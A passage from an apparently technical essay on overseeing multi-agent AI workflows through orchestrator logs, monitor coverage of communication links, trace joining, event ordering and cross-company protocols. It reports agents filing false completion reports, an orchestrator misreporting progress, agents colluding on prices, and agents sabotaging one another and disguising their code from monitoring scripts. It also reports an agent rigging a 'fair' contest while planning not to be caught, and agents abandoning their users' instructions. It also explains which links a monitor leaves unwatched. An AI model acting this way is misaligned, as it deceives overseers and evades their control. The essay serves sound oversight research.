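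The developers who advised on *InconLens* wanted the raw logs for the same reason. One of them used the tool on five runs in which Magentic-One failed to rebalance an investment portfolio. The milestones showed her where the runs diverged, but she found the causes in the sub-agents' actions. The file agent couldn't find the right paths, and in some runs the web searcher repeated its searches without producing an error message. This is a single case, and she had helped design the tool.

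A report can also be wrong about what an agent achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong branch and reported "Done." Because the merge and the test results were real, an orchestrator that received this report would have had little reason to doubt it. Side effects that an agent doesn't mention, such as a changed setting, never reach the orchestrator's record.

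Agents can pass information through files without the transfer appearing in the record. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) describes an agent that was run without its skills, which are reusable instructions and programs for particular tasks. The agent found leftover copies in the file system and executed them, but its record listed no skill calls. A sub-agent could use another sub-agent's files in the same way, and the orchestrator would see two apparently independent replies. Anthropic recommends that sub-agents save some results to files and send only a reference, which avoids losing detail when the results are restated. But the orchestrator's record then contains only the reference, and the file may change before a monitor opens it.

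The orchestrator's record is even less complete when a sub-agent delegates part of its task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers a chain in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C, so A cannot verify C's work directly and has to rely on B to do it. This also weakens the argument about split requests, because if B does the splitting, the individual requests appear in B's trace and not in A's.

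### When the orchestrator is at fault

Reid and colleagues warn that if the orchestrator divides the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, all the later work suffers. *SemaClaw* (2026) adds that the orchestrator's errors reach every downstream sub-agent before anyone can detect them. When the task fails, somebody has to reconstruct the full trace to find out whether the orchestrator divided the task badly, a sub-agent made a mistake or the handover went wrong.

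A monitor reading the orchestrator's record can catch some faults more easily than others. If the orchestrator misreads the question, a careful reader can compare the question with the faulty assignment, since the record contains both. A sub-agent's misleading reply is harder to catch because the record may contain nothing that contradicts it. Even contrary evidence doesn't always help. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which an orchestrator acted on one sub-agent's safety claims without calling an independent verifier, although the evidence supported another sub-agent's findings.

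Misreporting is the hardest fault to catch, because the orchestrator itself writes part of the record: the fact sheet, the plan and the progress ledger. The scaffolding can, however, save exact copies of all messages in a log that the orchestrator cannot edit. Suppose the orchestrator writes in the ledger that the searcher confirmed the pair with two sources, when the searcher's reply mentioned none. A monitor that reads only the ledger would miss the discrepancy. It is safer to read the saved messages and check the ledger against them.

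The saved messages matter for honest orchestrators too. Anthropic has agents in long conversations summarise completed phases and store the essentials outside the context window. After that, the orchestrator may no longer have the original wording of a sub-agent's reply in its context.

### Checks outside the orchestrator

An ordinary program can take over the bookkeeping. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) presents a system for mathematical research with a task ledger outside any model's context window. Each entry has a number, a description, an owner and a status, and software checks that every pending task has an owner. This makes it harder for an agent to cover up missing work with vague language. But the software cannot verify that a status is true, so the ledger will show no error if the searcher hands in the wrong pair and marks its task as complete.

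Replacing the orchestrator with a fixed program would remove the risk that a model misreads the task or misreports progress. It would also make the workflow less flexible, because the designer would have to know the steps in advance. *SemaClaw* notes that a model orchestrator can handle open-ended research because it can change how it divides the task as new information arrives.

A program can also check results before it accepts a report. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) tests a gate that accepts a claim of completion only when the observed state of the system meets a stated condition. Without the gate, agents made 21 false completion reports in one set of trials, even though the underlying system was healthy. With it, an agent whose work fails the check can try again for up to three rounds or about two minutes. Checking and retrying take time, and somebody has to write a condition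 that a program can test. This is easy for "the file is on this server", but to check an answer to the capitals question, the program would have to work out the answer itself.

*Agent Mesh* (2026) proposes getting an independent view of the run from a sidecar, a separate program that runs next to the orchestrator and intercepts model calls, tool calls and commits (the steps that make a change final). The paper found that delegated work mostly fails without an error: the agent's actions keep succeeding, but the outcome stops changing. In one incident, every call returned success, so the guards that watched for errors did not react, and the loop ended only because a person noticed it. A sidecar can compare successive rounds and stop an agent that is no longer making progress.

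*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that incident reports cover the messages between agents, their identities and permissions, and the workflow's architecture both as designed and as it was during the run. The two can differ because an orchestrator chooses its sub-agents as it goes. The paper also recognises a conflict between reporting incidents fully and protecting confidential information. Anthropic limits this problem by monitoring the pattern of its agents' decisions and interactions without reading individual conversations. This can reveal an agent that searches endlessly, but it would not reveal a wrong answer, such as an incorrect pair of capitals.

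Logs and checks can fail too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production system whose audit reported that all its rules held. The audit's summary program counted failed checks but ignored crashed ones. In a related fault, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time. This fault was found only when a test deliberately broke a new rule and the check still passed.

A person or a model can also read a sample of the sub-agents' full traces. If $f$ of $n$ traces contain a fault and a reader opens $m$ of them at random, the chance of opening at least one faulty trace is

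$$1 - \binom{n-f}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}$$

Someone who reads four of 20 traces at random has a 20% chance of picking a faulty one if only one is faulty, and about a 72% chance if five are. The reader also has to recognise the fault. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a recurring fault, such as the preference for content farms, but it will probably miss a single bad search.

The orchestrator's record can help a reader choose which traces to open. In *HTN-Orchestrate*, the orchestrator cites the evidence when it summarises its sub-agents' reports, so a reader can begin with a claim that has little support or follow a citation to its source. In the capitals example, this might lead the reader to the incomplete table of distances, but probably not to the page that the searcher had dismissed, because the searcher would have had no reason to cite it.

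## What is missed when agents communicate directly

In the capitals example, a monitor can read what the searcher sends directly to the coder only by watching one of those two agents. In a larger workflow, the number of agents to watch depends on which agents can write to which.

### How many agents a monitor must watch

Suppose that watching an agent reveals every message it sends and receives. Two agents have a link if either can write to the other, and a monitor can read all the messages on that link by watching either agent. To read every message in the workflow, the monitor must watch a set of agents that includes at least one end of every link, known in graph theory as a vertex cover.

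It follows that no two unwatched agents can have a link between them, because the monitor would miss whatever they wrote to each other. The smallest number of agents to watch is therefore

$$\tau = n - \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $\alpha$ is the size of the largest group of agents with no links inside it.

When an orchestrator communicates with five sub-agents, all five links end at the orchestrator, so a monitor can cover every link by watching that one agent. A chain of six agents also has five links, but the monitor must watch at least three agents, because the links between the first and second, third and fourth, and fifth and sixth agents have no agent in common. Watching the second, fourth and sixth covers the whole chain. If all six agents can write to one another, there are 15 links, and the monitor must watch five agents, because it would miss the link between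 any two it left unwatched.

| Design | Links among six agents | Agents to watch among six | Agents to watch among $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain | 5 | 3 | $n/2$, rounded down |
| Every agent can write to every other | 15 | 5 | $n-1$ |

In the last design, watching three of the six agents gives access to 80% of the links, leaving only the three links among the other agents unread. Reading those as well requires watching two more agents. How much the unread links matter depends on what passes over them, and two agents with something to hide could use one on purpose if they knew which agents the monitor watched.

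*AgentsNet* (2025) tests whether agents can solve this problem themselves. The agents exchange messages with their neighbours, and then each declares whether it is a coordinator, a role that could involve auditing behaviour or relaying messages. Every link should have a coordinator on at least one end. The agents must find a minimal cover, meaning one from which no coordinator can be dropped, but this may be larger than the smallest possible cover. In the orchestrator design, for example, the five sub-agents form a minimal cover because dropping any one of them would leave its link to the orchestrator uncovered, although the orchestrator alone would also cover every link.

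The calculation makes strong assumptions: the list of links is complete, the messages are readable text, and the monitor has full access to each agent it watches. Access is a particular problem when a workflow crosses company boundaries. *Learning to Hand Off* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) describes chains of agents in which no party holds the joint record, and reasoning, working notes and prompts stay private by design or by contract. If three of six fully connected agents belong to another company, a monitor on the other three can read everything that crosses the boundary, but not the messages on the three links between the other company's agents.

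### Relays and shared boards

A relay is a program or agent that receives every message and forwards it to the agent the sender chose. Because all messages pass through the relay, one reading point is again enough. The relay can also hold a message back, so it is an intervention point too.

Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows*, built a system with this property. Its agents communicate in ordinary language and follow no predefined workflow, but they are subject to one rule:

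$$(a_i \to a_j) \in \mathcal{C} \;\Rightarrow\; i = o \ \text{ or } \ j = o$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted messages and $o$ is the orchestrator. The orchestrator must send or receive every message, which means the same as requiring that it alone be a vertex cover.

The system performed well even though its agents couldn't write to one another directly. When all agents used the same strong model, it solved 64.2% of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. OWL, an established system with a predefined workflow, solved the same share with that model. With a weaker model for the worker agents, the system solved 63.6% and OWL 55.2%. But OWL also has agents that plan and coordinate centrally, so the comparison doesn't show what agents lose without direct communication.

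A relay can also be a simple message server. *Observable Agent Coordination in Distributed Systems*, by Theres, compares three small prototypes, each with two or three agents and a two-step task. The first had a central coordinator. In the second, peers elected a leader for each task. In the third, a hybrid, a coordinator split the task, agents picked up the parts themselves, and the server kept a permanent history of messages. Theres rated the state of the task as completely visible in the first and third prototypes but only partly visible in the second, where decisions were also harder to trace.

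The ratings are the author's own, and the tasks finished in 7 to 16 milliseconds, too fast for a language model to have taken part. All three prototypes sent messages through the same kind of server, so even the peers' messages passed through one place. The peer design kept no permanent history there, and each agent held its own record of what depended on what. The gap therefore arose at least partly because nobody had saved the messages, which is much easier to fix than the lack of a central coordinator.

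A shared board also lets an overseer read every message in one place, if all messages go through it and the overseer knows it exists. The monitor should save every version of the board, because an agent may overwrite or delete an entry between two readings. Carlini's compiler team had this with almost no extra work, since version-control software normally keeps earlier versions. An overseer would also need a log of who read what to find out which agents had seen an entry.

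Both remedies fail if the agents have another way to communicate. Suppose an orchestrator's five sub-agents can all write to a shared folder. Any two of them can then exchange messages, so an overseer has to watch five agents instead of one. The overseer could instead watch just the orchestrator and the folder, but only after realizing that the agents can communicate through the folder. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents communicated through a message board that nobody had planned.

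### What full access to messages does not reveal

Even a monitor that can read every message may not detect what the agents are doing together. The password theft described by Pramod and colleagues would be harder to recognise if no orchestrator handed out the steps. Among peers, one agent might ask a second to find the staff portal, the second might ask a third to draft an email, and a fourth might offer to open the account. Separate monitors could read every one of these messages without any of them finding enough to raise an alarm.

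If the watched agents form a vertex cover, meaning that every link has a watched agent on at least one end, every message appears in some watched record, but related messages may appear in different records. In a fully connected workflow of six agents, for example, each agent's record covers only five of the 15 links. Someone therefore has to combine the records and work out the order of events across separate logs.

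Agents can also influence one another without sending messages. An agent that changes a price, a file name or the load on a shared machine changes what other agents will read next. A diagram of message links does not show these routes, and removing them is often undesirable because the agents need the shared environment to do their work.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments in which such effects appeared. Anthropic did not test an overseer in any of them, so readers have to infer from the reported behaviour what one would have noticed.

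In one experiment, three to eight agents played sellers in a pricing game. All had the same wholesale costs, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. Sellers in this kind of game normally undercut one another until little profit is left. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. An overseer reading just one agent's messages would probably have caught this, since one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

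Anthropic then removed every direct channel, so there were no messages in which an overseer could have found an agreement. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed what each seller charged. An overseer of a single agent would have seen a seller check its competitors' prices and set its own, which is ordinary business. To notice the pattern, the overseer would have had to compare all the sellers' prices over time.

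This may be partly because agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The matching names were harmless, but the same tendency can overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they set up programs that requested access 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. An overseer of one agent could have noticed its high request rate, but would not have known how many others were doing the same.

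Messages can also hide a problem when an agent leaves something out. In one test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. The discussion can look sensible even if an agent never mentions its decisive fact, so a monitor would need to read the agents' prompts as well as their messages to discover what was missing.

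In a fourth experiment, by contrast, a single agent's record would have revealed a great deal. Three copies of the same model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing their work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. A copy of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as "typescript" so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

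That plan was in plain language, so a monitor with access to the agent's reasoning could have flagged it immediately. An overseer watching only the victim would have seen a program stop for no obvious reason. Someone who relied on the names of the programs running on the shared machine might have blamed the wrong agent. The messages were again of limited use because the agents had no planned channel for discussing the conflict. Many eventually settled it through text files and the notes attached to code changes.

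Newer models were better at making peace, and 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But a truce can take a decision away from the people who assigned the work. In several runs the agents held a performance contest between their programming languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. It proposed a fair test in its messages, but in its reasoning it warned itself not to be caught choosing convenient measures. An overseer would have needed that agent's reasoning to discover the motive, and the other agents' records to see the effect.

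### What comparisons of topologies have measured

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the comparisons, reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task type and design. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six sets of tasks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. All designs had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

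In the centralised design, an orchestrator checked the sub-agents' results before combining them. In the decentralised design, all agents debated and tried to reach a consensus. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct communication between peers. "Independent" agents had no contact, and a program simply joined their answers together.

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
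|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Average number of turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Error amplification in the trace | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The last row estimates, from the tokens in the execution trace, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't count wrong answers, so it is weaker evidence for an orchestrator than it seems. Kim and colleagues also compared failure rates, and the multi-agent designs failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The decentralised design solved slightly more tasks than the centralised one. Once the researchers accounted for the other measures of coordination, error amplification on its own no longer predicted performance.

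The better design depended on the task. On web research, the decentralised agents improved on a single agent by 9.2% and the centralised ones by 0.2%. On financial analysis, where an orchestrator could give separate questions to separate agents, the centralised design improved on a single agent by 80.8% and the decentralised one by 74.5%. Both were much worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last.

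Errors did less damage when an agent checked the results before passing them on, which is useful for oversight. However, the orchestrator itself did the checking, and the errors were unintentional, whereas an external monitor would be looking for deliberate misconduct.

*From Spark to Fire* found a pattern that appears to point the other way. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection that agents pass along their links. In the model, an error initially spreads when

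$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of transmission along a link, $\delta$ is the rate at which agents recover from the error, and $\rho(A)$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, measures how well connected the agents are. In the experiments, errors quickly reached most agents through a central hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised communication. This need not contradict Kim and colleagues. A hub that checks what it receives can stop an error, and one that passes it on can give it to everyone.

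*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) deliberately introduced faults, either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it would make mistakes or by inserting errors directly into its messages. Accuracy fell by about 5.5% in a hierarchy, 10.5% among peers and 23.7% in a chain. The paper attributes the hierarchy's smaller drop to the agent at the top, which saw several versions of the same answer and could notice when one was wrong. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the ranking is more likely to hold today than the exact figures.

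In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, deleted, altered or shortened messages in workflows running on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without changing the agents themselves. They tested these faults across 100 tasks. A chain completed 3.3% of its tasks, a hierarchy with a supervisor and one worker completed 3.2%, and a design they call "flat" completed 53.0%.

The name "flat" is a little misleading, because the design was the same chain with one extra link. The worker sent its evidence both to the agent that checked it and directly to the agent that made the final decision. When a fault deleted the first copy, the second still arrived, which raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. The extra link made almost no difference when the fault struck before the worker had produced the evidence. This result is good evidence for having a second route, but not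 for letting all agents write to one another.

The failures that remained were harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the workflow continues with no immediate sign of trouble but ends badly. Silent failures made up 51.6% of failures in the flat design, compared with about 18% in the other two, although they were about as common per run in all three. The extra link had mainly removed obvious failures, such as missing messages, while incomplete messages still got through. In one run, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. An overseer who waited for error messages would therefore have missed a larger share of failures in the flat design than in the other two, even though it was the most reliable.

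In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee kept the message routes fixed and varied the checks. Three agents answered 50 questions about Wikipedia passages with one check at the end, a check after every agent, or checks only when the system was unsure. A language model scored "transparency", meaning how clearly the agents explained their reasoning, at 0.55 when every agent checked its own output and at 0.37 in the other two cases. Clearer explanations help an overseer only if they are true. The additional checks and retries raised the average time per question from 22 to 102 seconds.

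These figures measure the quality of answers, the spread of errors or the clarity of explanations, not how often an outside monitor would catch a dishonest agent under each topology. The experiments show where mistakes tend to survive, and the derivation above shows only how many agents such a monitor would have to read.

### Where decentralised designs do better

Direct communication can save time because a result doesn't have to wait for an orchestrator that is busy with other agents. The advantage should grow with the number of agents, but small tests may not show it. In Theres's prototypes, the peers took 15.9 milliseconds per task, while the centrally coordinated team took 6.9. The peers were slower mainly because they first had to elect a leader and exchanged 18 messages instead of four. With at most three agents on one machine, the coordinator was never busy enough to become a bottleneck.

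Peers can also choose their own work sensibly. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were in code the lone agents had not been assigned. Excluding those flaws, the two methods were about equally efficient. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so the group's freedom to look elsewhere was valuable even though the group wasn't clearly more efficient.

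Putting one agent in charge does not always help. Anthropic also had groups of agents build a computer game over 12 hours. In some runs, the researchers used the prompt to name one agent chief executive and tell the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and the games were poor under every arrangement. The agents still had a forum and a shared code repository in all versions, so an overseer who read only the chief executive's record could have missed much of the work.

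A decentralised design is also less dependent on any one component. If a central coordinator crashes, the work stops, and so does any monitoring that relies on the coordinator, as Theres points out. A relay has the same weakness unless a second one is ready to take over. Separate routes can help a monitor, because a disagreement between two copies of a message is a sign that something has gone wrong. The comparison is less useful if both copies come from the same mistaken agent.

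Working without an orchestrator helps most when the orchestrator would have been the faulty agent. A faulty peer can mislead the agents it writes to, but it lacks an orchestrator's authority to rewrite every agent's assignment, and the other agents may have information that contradicts it. This protection is weaker if all the peers run on the same model, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes.

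Sometimes no central agent is acceptable because the companies involved won't show one another their records. Li and colleagues developed a method for agents in this situation to learn when to hand over work and to whom. After each handover, the receiving agent returns three numbers: its estimate of the future reward, the time taken and the reward so far. In four experiments, this method worked as well as one with access to everyone's records. An overseer who intercepted those numbers could see how well the agents expected the work to go, but would learn almost nothing about what they were doing.

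## Joining the logs of several agents and several organisations

To find out how "Jakarta and Bangkok" ended up in the final answer, an investigator may have to combine the logs of the orchestrator, the searcher and the coder. The combined record of all the steps taken for one task is called a trace. Software can assemble it if every agent labels its log entries for the task with the same identifier. Otherwise someone has to guess which entries belong together.

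### How software builds a trace

Engineers developed a method of joining logs for ordinary web services. When a task begins, the software generates a random trace identifier and sends it with every request made for that task. Each step also gets its own identifier, and its record, called a span, includes the identifier of its parent, the step that called it. A program later collects all the spans with the same trace identifier and links each one to its parent to form a tree.

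W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, specifies how requests carry the identifiers. Each request includes one line of text with a version number, a 32-character trace identifier, a 16-character parent identifier and two characters for settings. A trace identifier has $2^{128}$ possible values, so companies can generate identifiers at random without coordinating and practically never pick the same one.

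The W3C format links steps but doesn't specify what to record about them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, is writing a standard that specifies this for agents. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, tracing tools already had standard spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, calling an agent, running a tool and calling a model. A later version adds one for starting a workflow. The spans can include the agent's name and version, the model, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped.

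Traces include the text of instructions and messages only if developers turn this on. By default, a trace of the capitals example would show that the orchestrator called the searcher and how long the call took, but not the words "Jakarta and Bangkok". TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, adds that the spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are still drafts. TrueFoundry reports that the project's repository marks them as "Development". OpenTelemetry asks makers of existing tracing tools to keep producing the older version by default until the new one is stable. Two companies can therefore both follow the conventions and still produce logs with different field names.

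### The capitals example as a joined record

If the developer turns on the recording of text, the joined trace might look like this. All eight spans have the same trace identifier.

| Span | Parent | Step | Recorded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The orchestrator runs | The question and the final response |
| 2 | 1 | The orchestrator calls its model | The fact sheet and the plan |
| 3 | 1 | The orchestrator calls the searcher | The instruction and the reply, "Jakarta and Bangkok" |
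| 4 | 3 | The searcher calls its model | The search query |
| 5 | 3 | The searcher runs the search tool | The query and the results |
| 6 | 1 | The orchestrator calls the coder | The pair and the coder's answer |
| 7 | 6 | The coder calls its model | The coder's answer |
| 8 | 1 | The orchestrator calls its model | The final response |

A reader can start at the wrong answer and work back to the search results, although deciding which step to blame takes further analysis. The parent column helps only partly, because it shows which step called which, not where information came from. For example, the coder's parent is span 1, but the wrong pair came from span 3.

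A span has only one parent, so the parent link alone cannot show that a coder combined the results of three searchers. OpenTelemetry's general format allows extra links between spans, but a developer has to write the code that adds them. Zhang and colleagues handle this in their statistical model by letting a stage depend on several earlier stages. They also group the six logged steps of the capitals example into three stages (retrieval, reasoning and final response), because single log entries are often too small to analyse usefully.

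### What happens when an agent drops the identifier

If the searcher's scaffolding ignores the trace identifier it receives, its own requests go out without one. Dapr, a program that connects software services, creates a new identifier in this situation, according to its *W3C trace context overview*. Spans 4 and 5 would then form a separate small trace that looks complete. The orchestrator's trace would still contain span 3, because the orchestrator's side recorded the call. Someone reading that trace would see the instruction and the reply but not the search, and no error message would point to the gap.

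If the searcher writes directly to the coder, the orchestrator's trace is missing more records, because the coder's work also goes into the new trace. The orchestrator's trace then shows an answer from an agent that the orchestrator apparently never called. Similarly, if the second agent in a chain of six fails to pass the identifier on, the last four agents' records end up in a different trace. With an orchestrator and five sub-agents, one such failure separates only that sub-agent's own steps.

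An investigator can try to reconnect the logs by matching timestamps or text. Searching the other logs for "Jakarta and Bangkok" would probably work, but searching for "Done" would not. OpenTelemetry's conventions also include a conversation identifier, which helps if both agents recorded the same one.

Files cause a more basic problem because the trace identifier travels with requests, not with files on a shared board. If one agent writes a file and another opens it an hour later, the trace does not link the two agents unless the scaffolding stores the identifier in the file or logs both events. The accidental exchange of plan files at Thoughtworks would not have appeared in an ordinary trace as communication between agents.

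Some platforms provide little log data to join. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found no OpenTelemetry-compatible tracing in Agentverse, a service that hosts agents for their developers, and only a log of recent events. Because older entries become unavailable, the relevant ones may be gone by the time someone discovers a problem.

Traces can also break because companies save money by recording only some tasks. W3C warns that random decisions by each component leave fragments in every trace. If $k$ companies each record a share $p$ of tasks at random, they all record the same task with probability

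$$p^k$$

If three companies each independently record one task in ten, only one task in a thousand has a complete trace. If the other two follow the first company's choice, one in ten does. W3C's trace format has a flag that lets the caller tell the next company that it may have recorded the task. The flag is only a recommendation, partly because a caller could abuse it to make others record more than they can handle.

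### Why clocks do not settle the order

Even a joined trace may not show the order of some steps, and sorting them by timestamp is unreliable because each machine uses its own clock. Suppose the searcher's clock is three seconds fast. The searcher sends the pair at 12:00:05 but logs 12:00:08. The coder, whose clock is right, receives it almost immediately and logs 12:00:05. After sorting, the coder appears to have received the pair three seconds before the searcher sent it.

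This error is obvious, since nobody can receive a message before it is sent. It is much harder to notice when no message connects the two events, for example when two agents change the same setting and an investigator wants to know which reacted to the other.

Companies usually synchronise their clocks closely, and a language model often takes seconds to complete a step, so sorting log entries by time will often give the right order. It is unreliable when agents act within a fraction of a second of one another, or when one company's clock is badly off. Timestamps may also differ because one log records when a message arrived and another records when the model read it, which could be a minute later if the agent was busy.

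Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events without comparing clocks. He defined a relation, "happened before", written $a \to b$. It holds in three cases:

- $a$ and $b$ occur at the same agent, and $a$ comes first.
- $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is its receipt.
- There is an event $c$ such that $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

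If neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$ holds, the events are concurrent. Take the version of the capitals example with three messages:

1. $m_1$: the orchestrator sends the searcher its instruction.
2. $m_2$: the searcher sends "Jakarta and Bangkok" to the coder.
3. $m_3$: the coder sends its answer to the orchestrator.

$m_1$ was sent before $m_2$ was received, whatever the clocks show, because the searcher received its instruction before it sent the pair. But if the orchestrator revises its plan while it waits for $m_3$, the revision is concurrent with the search. Neither could have influenced the other through these messages, so their clock order matters little for explaining the result.

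Lamport also gave a way to record this with a counter. Each agent adds one to its counter $C$ at every event and attaches the current value to each message. When a message with value $C_m$ arrives, the receiver sets

$$C \leftarrow \max(C,\, C_m) + 1$$

If $a \to b$, then $a$ has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened before another, because concurrent events also get numbers, and one may be lower by chance. Vector clocks, a later refinement, solve this by labelling each event with a list of counts, one per agent. Comparing two lists shows whether one event happened before the other or they were concurrent. These labels are longer, and with 1,200 agents, each message may have to carry up to 1,200 numbers.

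For language-model agents, $a \to b$ means only that $a$ could have influenced $b$. The earlier message may have dropped out of the context window, or it may have had no effect on the model's output. Working out the relation also requires a complete list of messages. Lamport noted that a person could enter a request on one computer and then telephone a friend, who enters another request elsewhere. The computers have no record of the call and may number the second request before the first. A trace can get the order of events wrong in the same way if agents communicate through a file that nobody recognised as a message.

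The order of events also matters for judging whether a monitor raises its alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues judged this on traces that are each a single numbered list of messages, so the order was never in doubt. In logs merged from several agents, a flag raised on one agent may be concurrent with the harmful act of another, so whether it counts as timely or late could depend on how the logs were merged.

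### Consistent snapshots

An overseer may also want to know the state of the whole workflow at one moment, for example to see what is unfinished before pausing it. Asking every agent for its state can give an inconsistent picture, because the agents answer at slightly different times. Suppose the searcher reports its state just before it sends $m_2$, and the coder reports just after receiving it. The combined reports then show the coder with a pair of cities that no agent has sent, and an overseer might conclude that the coder made it up.

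A snapshot is consistent if it contains the sending of every message whose receipt it contains. It can also contain the sending of a message that no agent has received yet, because that message is still in transit. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, found a method that always produces a consistent snapshot without stopping the work. It uses a special signal called a marker. An agent that starts a snapshot, or receives its first marker, saves its state and immediately sends a marker along each of its outgoing routes. It then saves any messages that arrive on each incoming route until a marker has arrived on that route.

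In the capitals example, let the coder start the snapshot while the searcher is still working:

1. The coder saves its state, "nothing received", and sends a marker to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator receives the marker, saves its state, "$m_1$ sent, no answer yet", and sends a marker to the searcher.
3. Meanwhile, the searcher finishes and sends $m_2$. Then the marker reaches it. It saves its state, "$m_2$ sent", and sends a marker to the coder.
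4. The coder receives $m_2$ and then the marker. Because $m_2$ arrived after the coder saved its state but before the marker, the coder saves $m_2$ as a message in transit.

In the finished snapshot, the searcher has sent the pair and the coder hasn't received it yet. The message $m_3$ doesn't appear, because the coder sends it later. The agents may never have been in these states at the same instant, but the workflow could have passed through this combination of states.

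The snapshot method needs routes that deliver every message in the order it was sent. In a language-model workflow, the scaffolding would have to handle the markers, since a model might misinterpret or omit them. The snapshot would not include the agents' effects outside the workflow, such as emails already sent.

### Tracking who could have reached whom

The same idea can be used to monitor a group continuously. *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (Bakiri, Dubut and Mover, 2026) presents a program that checks whether information could have travelled between agents within a set time and number of hops. The order of contacts matters. If A communicates with B and B later communicates with C, information can get from A to C, but not from C to A, through those two contacts.

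The agents are simulated robots, not language models, and they bid for places to visit. Two robots can communicate when they are close enough, so the links change as they move. In a test with ten robots and about 12,000 time steps, the program took 267 seconds on average, or about 0.022 seconds per step. It identified the periods in which every robot could reach every other, and showed that they needed at most six hops to do so.

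Bakiri and colleagues tested how the method scales on 50 recordings for each group size. For each recording, the program checked only whether the other robots could reach one chosen robot over a limited number of hops. This took an average of 17 milliseconds per time step with 30 agents and 142 milliseconds with 50, more than eight times as long. Checking all 50 agents as possible destinations would take roughly 50 times as long, about seven seconds per step, which Bakiri and colleagues consider impractical. The program so far works only on finished recordings, and they next plan to build a version that runs alongside the agents.

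Language-model agents often take several seconds per step, so the present program might keep up with a group of 50 when checking one destination, but there is no reason to expect it to handle a thousand. Its result would show only that information could have reached an agent, not what the information was. The program would treat a route missing from the logs as no contact.

### When a workflow crosses company borders

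Agents from different companies increasingly need a common way to exchange tasks. The best-known is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google announced in 2025. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presents it as a way for agents to collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the goal of letting agents work together without access to one another's internal state.

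The Agentic AI Foundation, which supports open standards for agents, describes four things that A2A standardises. An agent card lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task has an identifier, a context identifier, a current state, a history and results. A message can contain text, files, web addresses or structured data. An artifact is what the task produced. Each agent's tools, memory, model and internal plan stay private.

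Suppose company A runs the orchestrator, company B runs the searcher, and they communicate through A2A. The records would be spread out like this:

| Record | Who holds it | What company A receives |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's prompts, plan and decisions | Company A | Everything |
| The instruction and the reply | Companies A and B | Everything |
| The state of the task, such as "working" or "completed" | Company B, which reports it to A | The reported states |
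| The searcher's reasoning, memory and tool calls | Company B | Nothing, unless B includes them in a message or result |
| The queries as they reached the search engine | The search engine's operator | Nothing |

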